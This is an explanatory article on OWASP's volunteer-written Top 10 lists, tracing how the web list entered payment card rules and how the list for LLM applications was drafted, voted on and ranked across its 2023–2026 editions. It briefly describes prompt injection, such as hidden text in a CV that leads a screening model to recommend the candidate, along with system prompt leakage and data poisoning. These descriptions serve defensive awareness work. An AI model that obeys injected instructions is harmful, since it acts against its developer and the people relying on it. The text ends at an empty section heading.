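# OWASP's volunteer-written security guidance for generative AI as a de facto standard

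## What OWASP is and how its first Top 10 list became a requirement

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on building and testing secure software. Its best-known publications are ranked lists of ten risks. The oldest covers web applications. A newer one, first published in 2023, covers applications built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Software vendors, auditors and public bodies now cite the newer list when they discuss the security of generative AI, although no law requires anyone to follow it and no formal standards body issued it. The history of the older list helps explain this standing. The payment card industry wrote that list into its security rules less than two years after OWASP first published it.

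### Who belongs to OWASP and who votes

OWASP dates its launch to 1 December 2001 and its incorporation as a United States nonprofit to 21 April 2004. It has 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities. Older documents use its earlier name, the Open Web Application Security Project. In each of its more than 275 projects, a group of volunteers maintains a document or a tool. OWASP (2017) described almost everyone associated with it, including its board, as a volunteer.

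According to OWASP's *Global Board* page, seven elected members serve two-year terms and set the foundation's strategy, policies and annual budget. Members vote between August and November. OWASP's *Membership Policy* (2024) sets ordinary dues at $50 a year, with lower rates for students and people in developing economies, and reserves the word "member" for people who pay or receive membership from the board. Taking part in a project does not make someone a member. Project leaders must be members, though active leaders can get a year's membership free.

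Contributors to a risk list don't automatically get a vote in the foundation, but anyone can buy one for $50. OWASP (2026) announced in September that its GenAI Security Project, which publishes the list for language models, had passed 30,000 members. That figure presumably counts participants, since the foundation defines a member much more narrowly.

### What the list for language models contains

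A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text in reply to its input. An LLM application is a product built around such a model. Its developer adds standing instructions and feeds in users' messages and perhaps company documents. The simplest applications show the model's output on a screen, while others use it to trigger an action, such as sending an email or changing a database record. Instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart, which accounts for much of what is new about securing these applications.

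Three of the risks on the list recur throughout the debate about it:

- Prompt injection is input that makes a model act against its developer's intentions: a job applicant hides a line of white text in a CV telling the screening model to recommend the candidate, and the model does.
- Sensitive information disclosure is the release of data to someone who should not have it: a support chatbot answers one customer's question with another customer's address.
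- Excessive agency arises when a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs: an assistant meant to summarise a mailbox can also delete messages, so one bad output empties it.

These are the top three entries, in order, of the August 2026 edition. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the next four as supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption of computing resources, and misinformation. The eighth is hidden context exposure, in which an attacker reads text that the application was meant to keep from users. The ninth is weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which many applications store documents for searching, and the tenth is improper handling of the model's output.

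Each entry explains the risk, describes possible attacks and recommends mitigations. OWASP (2026) adds mappings to other frameworks, including material from NIST, the American standards agency, and two catalogues kept by the nonprofit MITRE, ATLAS (attacks against AI systems) and CWE (types of software weakness). Each entry also has an identifier that includes the year, such as LLM07:2025. The year is needed because the 2026 edition reordered eight of the ten categories, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, so "LLM07" alone can refer to two different risks.

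### Kinds of standard, and four tests

People use the word "standard" loosely in this field. A formal standard comes from a body such as ISO or its European counterpart CEN-CENELEC, which adopt texts through a fixed procedure with national representation. A consortium specification comes from a group of organisations that agree to issue it, and it binds anyone who has to do business with them. A de facto standard is a document that people follow because others expect them to, although no formal standards body or law has adopted it.

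Jeff Williams led the work on the first OWASP Top 10, which became a de facto standard without going through a formal standards process. He recalls in *User:Jeff Williams* (Williams, 2015) that in the mid-1990s he chaired the group that wrote a maturity model for security engineering, which is now a formal standard, ISO 21827.

Anyone can look up whether ISO has adopted a text. With a de facto standard the only evidence is how people behave, and that evidence is easy to inflate, since publishers like to collect endorsements. Four tests make the judgement less impressionistic:

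1. Do people who did not write the guidance cite it? Citations by its own contributors, or by their employers, count for little.
2. Does ignoring it cost anything, such as a lost sale or a failed audit?
3. Does it have a serious rival? If a buyer would accept another document just as readily, the guidance is one option among several.
4. Can an outsider tell who meets it? Without that, anyone can claim to comply and nobody can show otherwise.

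A document can do well on one of these and badly on another. The web Top 10 did, and its results changed over time.

### The first list, 2003

The idea for the list came from meetings with several government agencies. Williams writes that officials agreed application security was an issue but told him they were managing their security by the SANS Top 20, a list of serious flaws in widely used network and infrastructure products. He decided that applications needed their own top ten. OWASP was then, in his words, "just a domain name and a few small projects". A small team at Aspect Security, the consultancy he and several colleagues had started in April 2002, led the drafting.

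Accounts differ on the date of the first Top 10, but the evidence for 2003 is far better than the evidence for 2001. Williams posted the press release, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (2003), to a mailing list on Sunday 12 January 2003, for release the next morning, and it announces "a new report". OWASP's *Top 10 2013* (2013) also gives 2003 and celebrates a tenth anniversary. The firm whose staff drafted the list did not exist in 2001. The earlier date comes from O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter by Steve Wilson, who started the list for language models. It says Williams wrote the first Top 10 in 2001, probably because OWASP itself began that year.

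From the start, OWASP intended buyers to use the list. In the press release, Stephen Christey, who edited MITRE's catalogue of known vulnerabilities, said the list gave consumers "a way of asking vendors to follow a minimum set of expectations" and of identifying those that fell short. In the introduction to the 2004 edition, OWASP (2004) went further, describing the entries as vulnerabilities requiring "immediate remediation" and encouraging organisations to join the companies that had adopted the list "as a minimum standard".

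The evidence behind the list was thin by later standards. The same introduction cites the "combined wisdom of OWASP experts" as its basis and gives no figures for how often each flaw occurred or how much damage it did. The experts had years of work for banks and governments to draw on and may well have been right, but readers had to take their selection on trust. Some of the experts also had a commercial interest in the subject. Williams says that many of Aspect's customers contacted the company after seeing its part in OWASP. He also says that he wrote the conference and chapter rules to stop vendors from using OWASP to market their products, a concern that returned in 2017 in a dispute over the web list.

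OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004) already listed many adopters. According to the page, the US Federal Trade Commission strongly recommended the list to all companies, and the Defense Information Systems Agency had included it among the key practices for certifying the military's IT systems. OWASP published the page as publicity and asked readers to send in more names, so it is weak evidence of how seriously any one organisation took the list. But its claim about the payment card industry is easy to check.

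### What the payment card rules required

Visa and MasterCard created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, in 2004. It applies to every merchant and service provider that stores, processes or transmits card data. Requirement 6.5 of version 1.0, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (15 December 2004), obliged them to develop web software based on "secure coding guidelines such as the Open Web Application Security Project guidelines". It referred readers to OWASP's website for "The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities" and listed ten vulnerabilities that a company's development process had to cover, from unvalidated input to insecure configuration management. These were the ten entries of OWASP's 2004 list, in the same order.

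The PCI DSS clause cited OWASP's guidelines only as an example, using the words "such as", but the ten items were still compulsory. The industry understood this. SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS* summarized the clause as apparently requiring every web-facing application to be tested for the OWASP top 10.

It is only partly clear how the list got into the card rules. Andrew van der Stock, then working on OWASP's longer development guide, had seen a draft of the rules in 2004 while discussing the guide's section on card handling with Visa. In *PCI*, a February 2005 message to a mailing list, van der Stock (2005) wrote that he had not realised the final version was out, and he seemed delighted that it mentioned the Top 10 explicitly. Despite the contact with Visa, the message does not read like a report of successful lobbying. The card rules also influenced OWASP, as van der Stock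 planned to edit his own text to match them.

In September 2006 a new body, the PCI Security Standards Council, took ownership of the rules. Five payment card companies had founded it, and Visa continued to enforce compliance among its own merchants and banks, as Visa's *Security Standards* explains. PCI DSS was now clearly a consortium specification, and part of its content came from a list written by volunteers. Version 1.1, the *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2006), no longer cited the list by title, but it kept OWASP's guidelines as the example and retained the ten items.

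The link was closest in 2009. Under a note in version 1.2.1, if OWASP updated its guide, "the current version must be used for these requirements". OWASP was about to show a draft of a new Top 10 at a conference in Washington. *PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10* (Coates, 2009) quotes the note in full and points out that merchants would have to defend against whatever was on the new list as soon as the final version appeared. Coates's reading is open to some doubt, because the note refers to "the OWASP guide" and OWASP also had a separate, much longer guide, but the ten numbered items favour it. If he was right, volunteers could change the obligations of every business that took cards without a vote by the Council. OWASP's members had not elected the people in charge either, as the foundation did not hold its first board election until 2011.

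In October 2010 the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2010) replaced the OWASP guide in the note with "industry best practices". It gave three examples, the OWASP guide, the SANS CWE Top 25 and CERT Secure Coding, so a merchant could now cite one of OWASP's rivals instead. Under the same document, an assessor read the company's development procedures to see whether they required training in secure coding, and interviewed a sample of developers to find out whether they knew the subject. The assessor also checked that processes were in place against each listed vulnerability, and marked the result "in place" or "not in place". The assessor graded the company against the Council's items rather than the Top 10 as such.

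Judging by the copy in Cloudaware's *6.5 Address common coding vulnerabilities in software-development processes*, version 3.2.1 kept that wording with small changes. Version 4.0 followed in March 2022. The current text, version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), requires companies to develop their software "based on industry standards and/or best practices for secure development". A second clause lists the types of attack that developers must know how to prevent, including injection, attacks on cryptography and attacks on access control. Neither clause mentions OWASP, which is named only in the explanatory column beside the requirements on secure development. There, the Council suggests OWASP's code review guide as further reading and its risk rating method as one possible source.

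One can call this a demotion, or say that the rules absorbed the list so thoroughly that citing it became unnecessary. These clauses no longer require merchants to follow the Top 10 itself, but merchants must still guard against flaws that were on the 2004 list, including injection, cross-site scripting and broken access control.

### OWASP's own position

OWASP changed its mind about the list's purpose soon after the card industry took it up. The 2004 edition had recommended adopting the list as a minimum standard. *Top 10 2007* (van der Stock and Williams, 2007) described itself as "first and foremost an education piece, not a standard" and asked readers not to make it their policy without talking to OWASP first. It counted at least 300 issues that affect web application security, of which the list covered ten. In an interview with Pivot Point Security (2020), van der Stock conceded that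 the warning had not worked. He said the list had raised awareness, "but it also got adopted as the standard", because ten items look manageable and people conclude they need nothing more.

OWASP now calls the Top 10 "primarily an awareness document" and says that anyone who codes or tests against it should treat it as "the bare minimum and just a starting point". This is because the list names risks, many of which are hard to test for. Most forms of testing cannot detect "insecure design", an entry in the 2021 edition. Adequate logging is almost as hard to test. A tool can detect that a program keeps no logs, but finding out whether anyone reads them and acts on them takes interviews and records of past incidents.

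For verification, OWASP recommends a different document, its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which it describes as a basis for testing the technical security controls of web applications and a list of requirements for developers. OWASP wrote each item so that a tester can check it. It calls the ASVS the only acceptable choice for companies that sell security tools, and it discourages any claim that a product fully covers the Top 10, "because it's simply untrue". Williams had complained years earlier about firms that advertised "OWASP Compliance".

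The problem has grown as the categories have widened. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review of the latest web edition from a penetration tester's point of view, found that five of the ten categories now cover more than 30 CWE weakness types each. NVISO advises against ordering a test "according to the Top 10", because with categories that broad, the tester has no fixed list of things to try and the client can't know what the tester left out.

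OWASP has not been consistent about this. On its project page for the 2025 edition, it calls the list "the reference standard for the most critical web application security risks" and says that companies should adopt it. Outside OWASP, MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)* also recommends the list to customers as a way to ask development teams to "follow minimum expectations for secure code". Christey said almost the same thing in January 2003.

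## How the first Top 10 for LLM applications was written in 2023

Like the web list twenty years earlier, the list for language models started inside a company that sells application security tools. Steve Wilson was chief product officer at Contrast Security, where Jeff Williams, who had led the first web list, was chief technology officer. In The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, an interview from early June 2023, Wilson said he had spent his career on large business software and had never worked in security until he joined Contrast two and a half years before.

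### A first draft from ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, Wilson looked for research on the security of large language models. He found plenty about AI in general but little organised work on LLMs. As he recounts in his O'Reilly chapter, he collected the available papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarise them. He then gave it a few entries from the current web Top 10 and asked it to draft a list for LLMs in a similar format. The result looked interesting, so he sent it to Williams for an opinion, without telling him it was "primarily machine generated".

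Williams, a colleague and the list's first reviewer, didn't know how Wilson had produced it. By Wilson's account on the podcast, Williams replied that "this is better than what anybody starts with" and told him to submit it to OWASP as a project.

When Wilson told the story on the podcast in June 2023, he said he had done a lot of research and written the list "just for fun", and he didn't mention ChatGPT. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, which appeared shortly after version 1.0, describes him working alone on version 0.1 in one weekend. The three accounts are compatible, but only the book says that a chatbot did most of the drafting.

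The ten entries of that draft, as Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023) listed them in June, were:

1. prompt injections
2. data leakage
3. inadequate sandboxing (too little isolation between the model and other systems)
4. unauthorized code execution
5. SSRF, or server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests on the attacker's behalf
6. overreliance on LLM-generated content
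7. inadequate AI alignment (the model's objectives don't match its intended use)
8. insufficient access controls
9. improper error handling
10. training data poisoning

Several of these entries are familiar web flaws moved to a new setting, as one would expect from a language model that had the web list as its example. The sixth warned against relying on machine-written text without human oversight. Within a few weeks, more than a hundred people were working on the draft, and they threw out half of the entries.

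### Eight weeks

OWASP (2023) announced the project on 23 May, just after its board had approved it. In the announcement, OWASP invited people to join a chat channel on Slack and a shared folder on GitHub. It also gave details of a kick-off video call on 31 May and suggested twelve articles for newcomers to the subject.

Wilson had expected ten or fifteen people to be interested. By about the second week of June, 260 had signed up and 170 had joined the kick-off call. The group gave itself eight weeks to finish the list. Wilson said on the podcast that they were hurrying because companies were rushing LLM features to market with no basic guidance on doing it safely, and because the field would look entirely different by the time a slower project published anything.

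Others publicized the list before it was finished. Divinsky (2023), in *OWASP Top 10 LLM risks*, explained the draft on a security vendor's blog. The post is dated 29 May, two days before the kick-off call, but someone evidently edited it later, because it mentions a discovery made on 6 June. Still, one of its examples, unauthorized code execution, was an entry only in version 0.1, so the vendor was almost certainly presenting the draft before July. Divinsky told readers that the list detailed the "impact, exploitability, and frequency" of each flaw, but the draft had been generated with ChatGPT from papers and blog posts, and nobody had measured how often the flaws occurred.

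### From 43 proposals to ten

According to the introduction to version 1.1 (OWASP, 2023), the group brainstormed for a month and members wrote up 43 distinct threats. Several rounds of voting reduced these to ten. A sub-team then worked on each entry and put it out for public review. Infosecurity Magazine reports "over 45 vulnerabilities proposed in version 0.5". That can't be literally true, since version 0.5 has ten entries, and the magazine probably meant the proposals made on the way to it. The project's figure of 43 is the better one, and the higher figure may include duplicates.

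The introduction gives no vote counts and doesn't state who could vote or whether newcomers to the Slack channel had the same say as specialists. Most of the voting must have taken place in June, because version 0.5, released a month after the kick-off call, already had its ten entries.

Version 0.5 dates from 1 July 2023. The entries in OWASP (2023), the version 0.5 document, carry that publication date, and Trend Micro gave the same date at the time. OWASP's website dates the post announcing it 4 May 2023, before the project existed. But in the post, OWASP says the project launched "just five weeks ago", which suggests it was written at the end of June. The post looks like a copy of a LinkedIn article, with the placeholder text for missing image descriptions still in it, so the wrong date was probably introduced when someone copied it.

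By OWASP's count, version 0.5 kept half of the original entries and replaced the rest. Sandboxing, code execution, SSRF, alignment and error handling no longer had separate entries. The five new entries were insecure output handling, denial of service, supply chain, excessive agency and insecure plugins (add-ons that connect a model to outside services). This improved on the machine's draft because most of the new entries deal with what happens when developers connect a model to other software, the part of the problem that web developers in 2023 were least likely to know about.

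Version 0.9, the release candidate, followed in July. OWASP (2023) reported that the group had merged two entries, added one that had narrowly missed the previous version, and assigned at least 12 experts to each entry. Ten teams of 12 would have required nearly all of the roughly 125 active contributors, so many people probably served on more than one team.

The entry on prompt injection became more honest and more useful during this second month of work. Wilson said on the podcast that he had hoped one of the experts would have "a hardcore answer" to the problem, but none did. Version 0.5, the July draft, nevertheless recommended "robust input validation and sanitization" to filter out malicious prompts, as one would for a web form. A developer who followed that advice might have trusted the filter. Version 0.9 dropped the recommendation and warned that there was "no fully reliable way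 to prevent an attack within the LLM itself". It advised developers to limit what the model can do and to make it ask the user before it sends or deletes an email.

### The ten risks and their order

Version 1.0 kept the ten entries of version 0.9 in the same order, and so did version 1.1.

| Rank | Risk | What goes wrong | Rank in version 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against its developer's intentions | 1 |
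| 2 | Insecure output handling | Other software accepts the model's output without checking it | 2 |
| 3 | Training data poisoning | Someone tampers with the data a model learns from | 3 |
| 4 | Model denial of service | Costly requests slow the service or run up its bills | 4 |
| 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | A third party's model, data or plugin is flawed or malicious | 5 |
| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals confidential data | 7, as "data leakage" |
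| 7 | Insecure plugin design | A plugin accepts unsafe input or has weak access control | Apparently a merger of 6 and 10 |
| 8 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 8 |
| 9 | Overreliance | People or systems depend on wrong output without oversight | 9 |
| 10 | Model theft | Someone copies or steals a proprietary model | New |

Seven of the ten never moved after 1 July, so the ranking was largely settled after one month.

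John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the consultancy Kainos and a member of the core group, explained the order of the list to Infosecurity Magazine. The team considered how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how relevant to the way people use LLMs. Prompt injection came first "because you will face it regardless of what model you use", while insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only applications with plugins.

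That reasoning explains the top of the list better than the rest. Overreliance can happen with any model, yet it came ninth. Training data poisoning came third, although many of the list's intended readers were building on models that other companies had trained. Data Center Knowledge's *Securing AI*, a critique of the list, considered poisoning a risk for publicly available training data but "not so much for internal data". It seems that the votes determined the order and the explanation came afterwards.

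The entries cited published research and demonstrations, such as attacks on ChatGPT plugins, but no incident data went into the ranking. In version 0.5, prompt injection had nine such references. Denial of service, in fourth place, had two, an academic paper and a tweet. A demonstration can prove that an attack works, but not that it is more common or more damaging than the one ranked below it.

There were few incidents to count in June 2023. ChatGPT was about six months old, and few companies had run an LLM product long enough for anyone to attack it. Even the best-known incident, in which OpenAI lost some user data, was classified in different ways. Wilson called it an insecure web application problem rather than an LLM problem, while version 0.5 used it as an example of a supply chain attack. Wilson told Security Boulevard that he expected later editions to draw more on real breaches.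 By September a contributor, Emmanuel Guilherme Jr., was leading an effort to collect such data for version 2.0, according to the project's newsletter (OWASP, 2023).

### How many people wrote it

The published figures for participation vary, mainly because they come from different weeks.

| Date | Signed up | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | 260 | not given |
| Version 0.5, 1 July | over 370 | over 100 |
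| Version 0.9, July | over 440 | over 125 |
| Version 1.0, by 3 August | nearly 500 | over 130 |
| Version 1.1, 16 October | nearly 500 | over 125 |

The figures for version 1.0 come from Security Affairs. Infosecurity Magazine gives less precise but consistent figures for the same version, with over 400 members and over 100 active, and adds that there were 15 core members. OWASP's slightly lower count of active contributors in October was probably carried over from older text, since it is the same "over 125" that appeared in version 0.9.

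OWASP describes the nearly 500 people who signed up as "experts", which is generous because anyone could join. On the podcast, Wilson invited listeners to join the Slack channel and "just hang out and lurk". About a quarter of those who signed up, or 100 to 130 people, were active at each stage for which there are figures. This group is the better measure of who wrote the list, although the project never defined "active". It is still large for a document of this size, and far larger than the small team at Aspect Security that drafted the first web list.

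### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

On 3 August, Paganini (2023) reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* that version 1.0 had been released. This was nine weeks after the kick-off call, so the project missed its deadline by about a week at most. Infosecurity Magazine introduced the list as "the first industry standard" for large language models. According to Sotiropoulos, the announcement had 30,000 views on social media within a day. The US health department had already cited version 0.5 in July, although OWASP had called it a "preview".

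The cover of version 1.1 is dated 16 October, and OWASP (2023) gave the same date in its October newsletter. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) followed on 18 October. Some accounts date the version to August, perhaps because Infosecurity Magazine reported soon after version 1.0 that the group planned "a light update" within days.

Ads Dawson of the AI company Cohere led the update. According to the announcement, the community made 35 suggestions. The volunteers closed 55 GitHub issues (reported problems or suggestions) and 17 pull requests (proposed edits that the maintainers can accept), according to the newsletter. The two totals can both be correct, because people also used issues to report problems with the website and the diagrams.

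Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM update bridges the gap between app sec* (2023) found "only minor changes" in version 1.1 apart from a new diagram of how data flows through a typical LLM application and where the risks arise. This slightly understates the update, which also redefined insecure output handling. Versions 0.5 and 0.9 had defined it as a type of prompt injection, which made it hard to see why it needed its own entry. Version 1.1 defined it as a failure to check the model's output before passing it to other systems, and explained how that differs from overreliance.

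### Why it was so fast, and what went wrong

Much of the speed came from the format. Wilson didn't have to invent a structure or explain what a Top 10 was for, and the contributors knew what an entry should contain. They also had nothing to sign, and their employers didn't have to negotiate a membership contract. OWASP names a wiki and the Slack channel as the main places for collaboration and invites anyone with a suggestion to open an issue or send a pull request on GitHub.

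The list also had no competitors. In the May announcement, Wilson wrote that developers had no "single, well-organized and vetted resource" on LLM security. A list with OWASP's name on it only had to be better than nothing and be published first.

Vendors had a commercial reason to help. Wilson said on the podcast that it is hard to write security tools "if you don't know what the rules are", and that Contrast was "absolutely" looking into such tools. Once a list of vulnerabilities and mitigations existed, he said, companies could start to automate the checks. Some of the people choosing the risks worked for companies that hoped to sell the remedies, much as Aspect had gained customers from its part in the web list, though this doesn't mean they chose the wrong risks.

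The haste caused errors in the text. Version 0.5 misspelt "poisoning" in the heading of the entry on it and warned that poisoned data could lead to "unbiased opinions", presumably meaning biased ones. The same entry referred readers to "Inadequate Sandboxing", which the group had just removed from the list. Version 1.1 was supposed to fix such errors, but its section headed "About Version 1.1" only repeats the paragraphs before it and mentions no changes. Its summary page still links to four entries from version 0.1.

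Users later reported more errors on OWASP's GitHub page: dead links in the PDF and a bullet point missing from the model theft entry in the project's own source text. None of these errors is serious in an awareness document, but they would matter more to an auditor who wanted to quote an entry's exact wording and found two versions of it.

Critics at the time worried more about how long the list would last. Michael Erlihson, a data scientist at Salt Security, told Security Boulevard in June that any list of LLM vulnerabilities was "likely to become outdated quickly". Wilson's answer was to publish anyway and update the list every six to twelve months. That was reasonable for developers, who needed help that summer, but less satisfactory for anyone who planned to write the list into a contract or a test.

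The contributors argued about what belonged on the list, and Wilson was surprised by how hotly they debated the question "what is a vulnerability in this space?" Some entries depended on human behaviour as much as on code, and he had begun to think of many of them as AI safety rather than AI security. Overreliance was the obvious example. Chris Hughes of the security firm Aquia conceded that it wasn't necessarily "a direct technical vulnerability" but thought it one of the most pertinent risks in the draft. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that it belonged there because LLMs are built on human language, which makes such threats relevant.

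Not every contributor agreed. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, one of them, rharang, called the related entry on misinformation in the next edition "not really strictly a security issue", but was still glad that OWASP had a list at all. The group also hadn't settled what to call the ten items when it published version 1.0. In September 2023, after that release, the project's style lead, Jason Ross, asked the group whether they should be called vulnerabilities or risks. Version 1.1 mostly stayed with "vulnerabilities".

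Wilson and Sotiropoulos told Infosecurity Magazine that they didn't expect the ten entries to change, though they were already planning a version 2.0 for early 2024. The next edition was labeled 2025 and had no separate entries for insecure plugin design or model theft.

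## How the 2025 and 2026 editions were ranked

Version 2.0 of the list came out in November 2024 as the 2025 edition. Volunteers again chose the risks by vote. Wilson had hoped to use data on real failures as well, but he didn't have enough until the August 2026 edition, in which incident records counted for a quarter of the ranking. Those records contained surprisingly little about prompt injection, which has ranked first in every edition.

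### A survey and a call for data

The project began work on the 2025 edition by surveying practitioners, who gave their opinion of the existing list and ranked possible subjects for the next one. As Mello reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, more than 100 people replied, and about three-quarters of them were either new to the project or had only followed it until then. Many wrote that their companies were interested in the project, and according to Wilson, a lot of those companies were AI security startups. Data privacy was a leading concern. Respondents also asked for advice on safety and bias, which surprised Wilson because application security teams had not usually had to deal with either.

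Answers from a hundred people who chose to respond are much better evidence of what a project's readers want to read about than of which risks do the most damage. Wilson wanted firmer evidence for version 2.0 and promised "a significant new focus on data gathering". His model was OWASP's other lists, which draw on sources such as CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

CVE descriptions did not suit the risks of language models. Wilson compared these risks with SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an input field. Whether a program is vulnerable to SQL injection is a yes-or-no question. But every language model takes in untrusted text, so its developer has to ask how vulnerable it is, and to what. A catalogue of individual flaws has no obvious place for that kind of answer. Wilson said the project was working with MITRE and others on a standard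 way to record these risks.

OWASP (2024) was promoting the version 2 project by April. *Call for Data! Contribute Now to the Top 10 for LLM 2.0* (2024) invited security professionals, companies and researchers to email their datasets between 20 May and 30 June. Contributors could propose new risks from 15 May to 15 June, according to an unofficial copy of the project's wiki page *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024). OWASP presented 34 candidates in its June newsletter and opened the first round of voting on 16 June, two weeks before the call for data closed, so that round went ahead without the data.

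### From 34 candidates to ten

In its July newsletter, OWASP (2024) linked to the raw and collated votes on GitHub. This was an improvement on 2023, when the introduction to the list gave no vote counts. OWASP had told readers in the June newsletter that "all of us need to vote", so the voters were presumably people who followed the project closely enough to take part. Prompt injection did very well, as the editor, Krishna Sankar, had expected. AI agents, which plan and act through tools, had become more important since the first edition and had two candidates, "Vulnerable Autonomous Agents" and "Agent Autonomy Escalation".

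Two more candidates, C27 ("System Prompt Leakage") and C06 ("Bypassing System Instructions Using System Prompt Leakage"), concerned the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Members discussing them on Slack distinguished between an attacker who reads confidential information in the prompt and one who uses the prompt to get around the model's rules. Sankar suggested using existing entries instead of adding a new one: the leak could go under sensitive information disclosure, the tampering under prompt injection, and a filter to keep the instructions out of the model's replies under insecure output handling.

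The group gave system prompt leakage its own entry, ranked seventh. OWASP (2024) said that the community had requested it and that real exploits existed. Many developers had assumed that nobody could read their system prompts, but recent incidents had proved them wrong. OWASP did not add any of the proposed entries on agents. It expanded the excessive agency entry to cover more autonomous systems and, a year later, covered agents at length in a separate list.

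These mergers affected the ranking as much as the votes did. Overlapping candidates may split their supporters and both rank low, while merging them can combine that support. If Sankar's proposal had won, system prompts would no longer have been listed as a separate risk, even though voters had rated them highly. The votes were public, but the merger decisions came out of discussions on Slack and among the core team, which are harder for outsiders to reconstruct.

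The July schedule set deadlines of 1 August for merging, 1 September for data analysis and a ranking vote, and 15 September for editing, with publication on 1 October. The project missed the later dates. On 24 September, Sankar (2024) was still telling readers of the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications Newsletter* to vote "when the time comes". The wiki page gave the deadline for drafts as 4 October, three days after the planned publication. It marked insecure plugin design for removal and listed four possible additions, which were backdoor attacks, system prompt leakage, insecure design, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents and passes them to the model with the user's question.

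On 8 October Sankar asked readers to vote for their favourite candidates. Eight entries in the 2025 edition descend from the 2023 list. The other two, system prompt leakage and RAG (listed as "vector and embedding weaknesses"), were among four new candidates. The remaining new candidates, backdoor attacks and insecure design, did not get their own entries.

OWASP's *Episode 23* (2024) records that the project was still finalising the list at its meeting on 23 October. The project published the list on 19 November, seven weeks late. That is a small delay for a volunteer project, and much of the extra time seems to have gone into deciding what the entries should be.

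In July, Sankar had written that the data collection would "form the basis for v2". But in the November release, Wilson credited brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals, and did not mention a dataset. He later told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions. The 2025 ranking, like its predecessor, was based on expert opinion, though it drew on a larger group and was better documented.

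### The three editions side by side

The table lists each risk across the three editions under its 2026 name, with earlier names in brackets. Some pairings are approximate because OWASP widened most of the entries it renamed.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
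| Data and model poisoning | 3 (training data poisoning) | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 (model denial of service) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 (overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 (system prompt leakage) | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 (insecure output handling) | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

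Only prompt injection has kept the same number in every edition. Part of the former model theft entry now falls under unbounded consumption, which covers attackers cloning a model by sending it large numbers of requests.

Sensitive information disclosure rose the most in the 2025 edition, from sixth to second, as one might have guessed from the survey. Misinformation stayed ninth under its new name, despite the objection that it is hardly a security issue. In the July newsletter, Sankar had broadened the list's aim to include users' safety and trust as well as security.

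Improper output handling has fallen furthest, from second to tenth over three editions, although its scope has grown. The 2026 entry adds harm from control codes that a programmer's terminal executes and from links that a program opens automatically. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped "because everything above it got more urgent", and that the risk had not shrunk. Because the ranks are relative, a company whose software feeds model output straight into a database has no less reason to worry about this risk than it did in 2023.

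### The incident records

The 2026 edition appeared on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Cyber Security News names Wilson and Rock Lambros as its leaders. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives its length as 122 pages, compared with 46 for the previous edition.

The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team then built classifiers, programs that sort each record by type of risk. The classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the records, or 86%. The ranking excluded the other 1,075.

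OWASP loosely calls these records "real-world AI security incidents". Vulnerability databases list reported flaws in products, whether or not anyone has used them in an attack. They normally count a flaw in a popular product once, however many customers it exposes, and often omit flaws in hosted services, which the vendor can fix on its own servers. Harm databases list cases in which an AI system hurt someone, and these need not involve an attacker or even a software flaw. The records are still a great improvement on a hundred survey responses, but a count of them doesn't measure how often each kind of failure happens.

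The ranking also depends on the mix of sources. A chatbot's wrong answer is unlikely to appear in a vulnerability database, because there is usually no specific flaw to report, but it belongs in a harm database. Most of the misinformation records therefore probably came from the harm database. Misinformation might have ranked even higher if the team had added a second harm database, and near the bottom if it had used only vulnerability databases.

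ReversingLabs and Citadelo report the totals without an error rate for the classifiers or any comparison with human readers. Even a modest error rate could affect the ranking. If the classifiers misfiled one record in ten, about 660 records would be in the wrong category, as many as the average category would hold if there were only ten. Random mistakes would partly cancel out, but a consistent mistake, such as filing attacks under their consequences instead of their causes, would not and could move a risk far down the ranking.

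### How a vote and a count became one ranking

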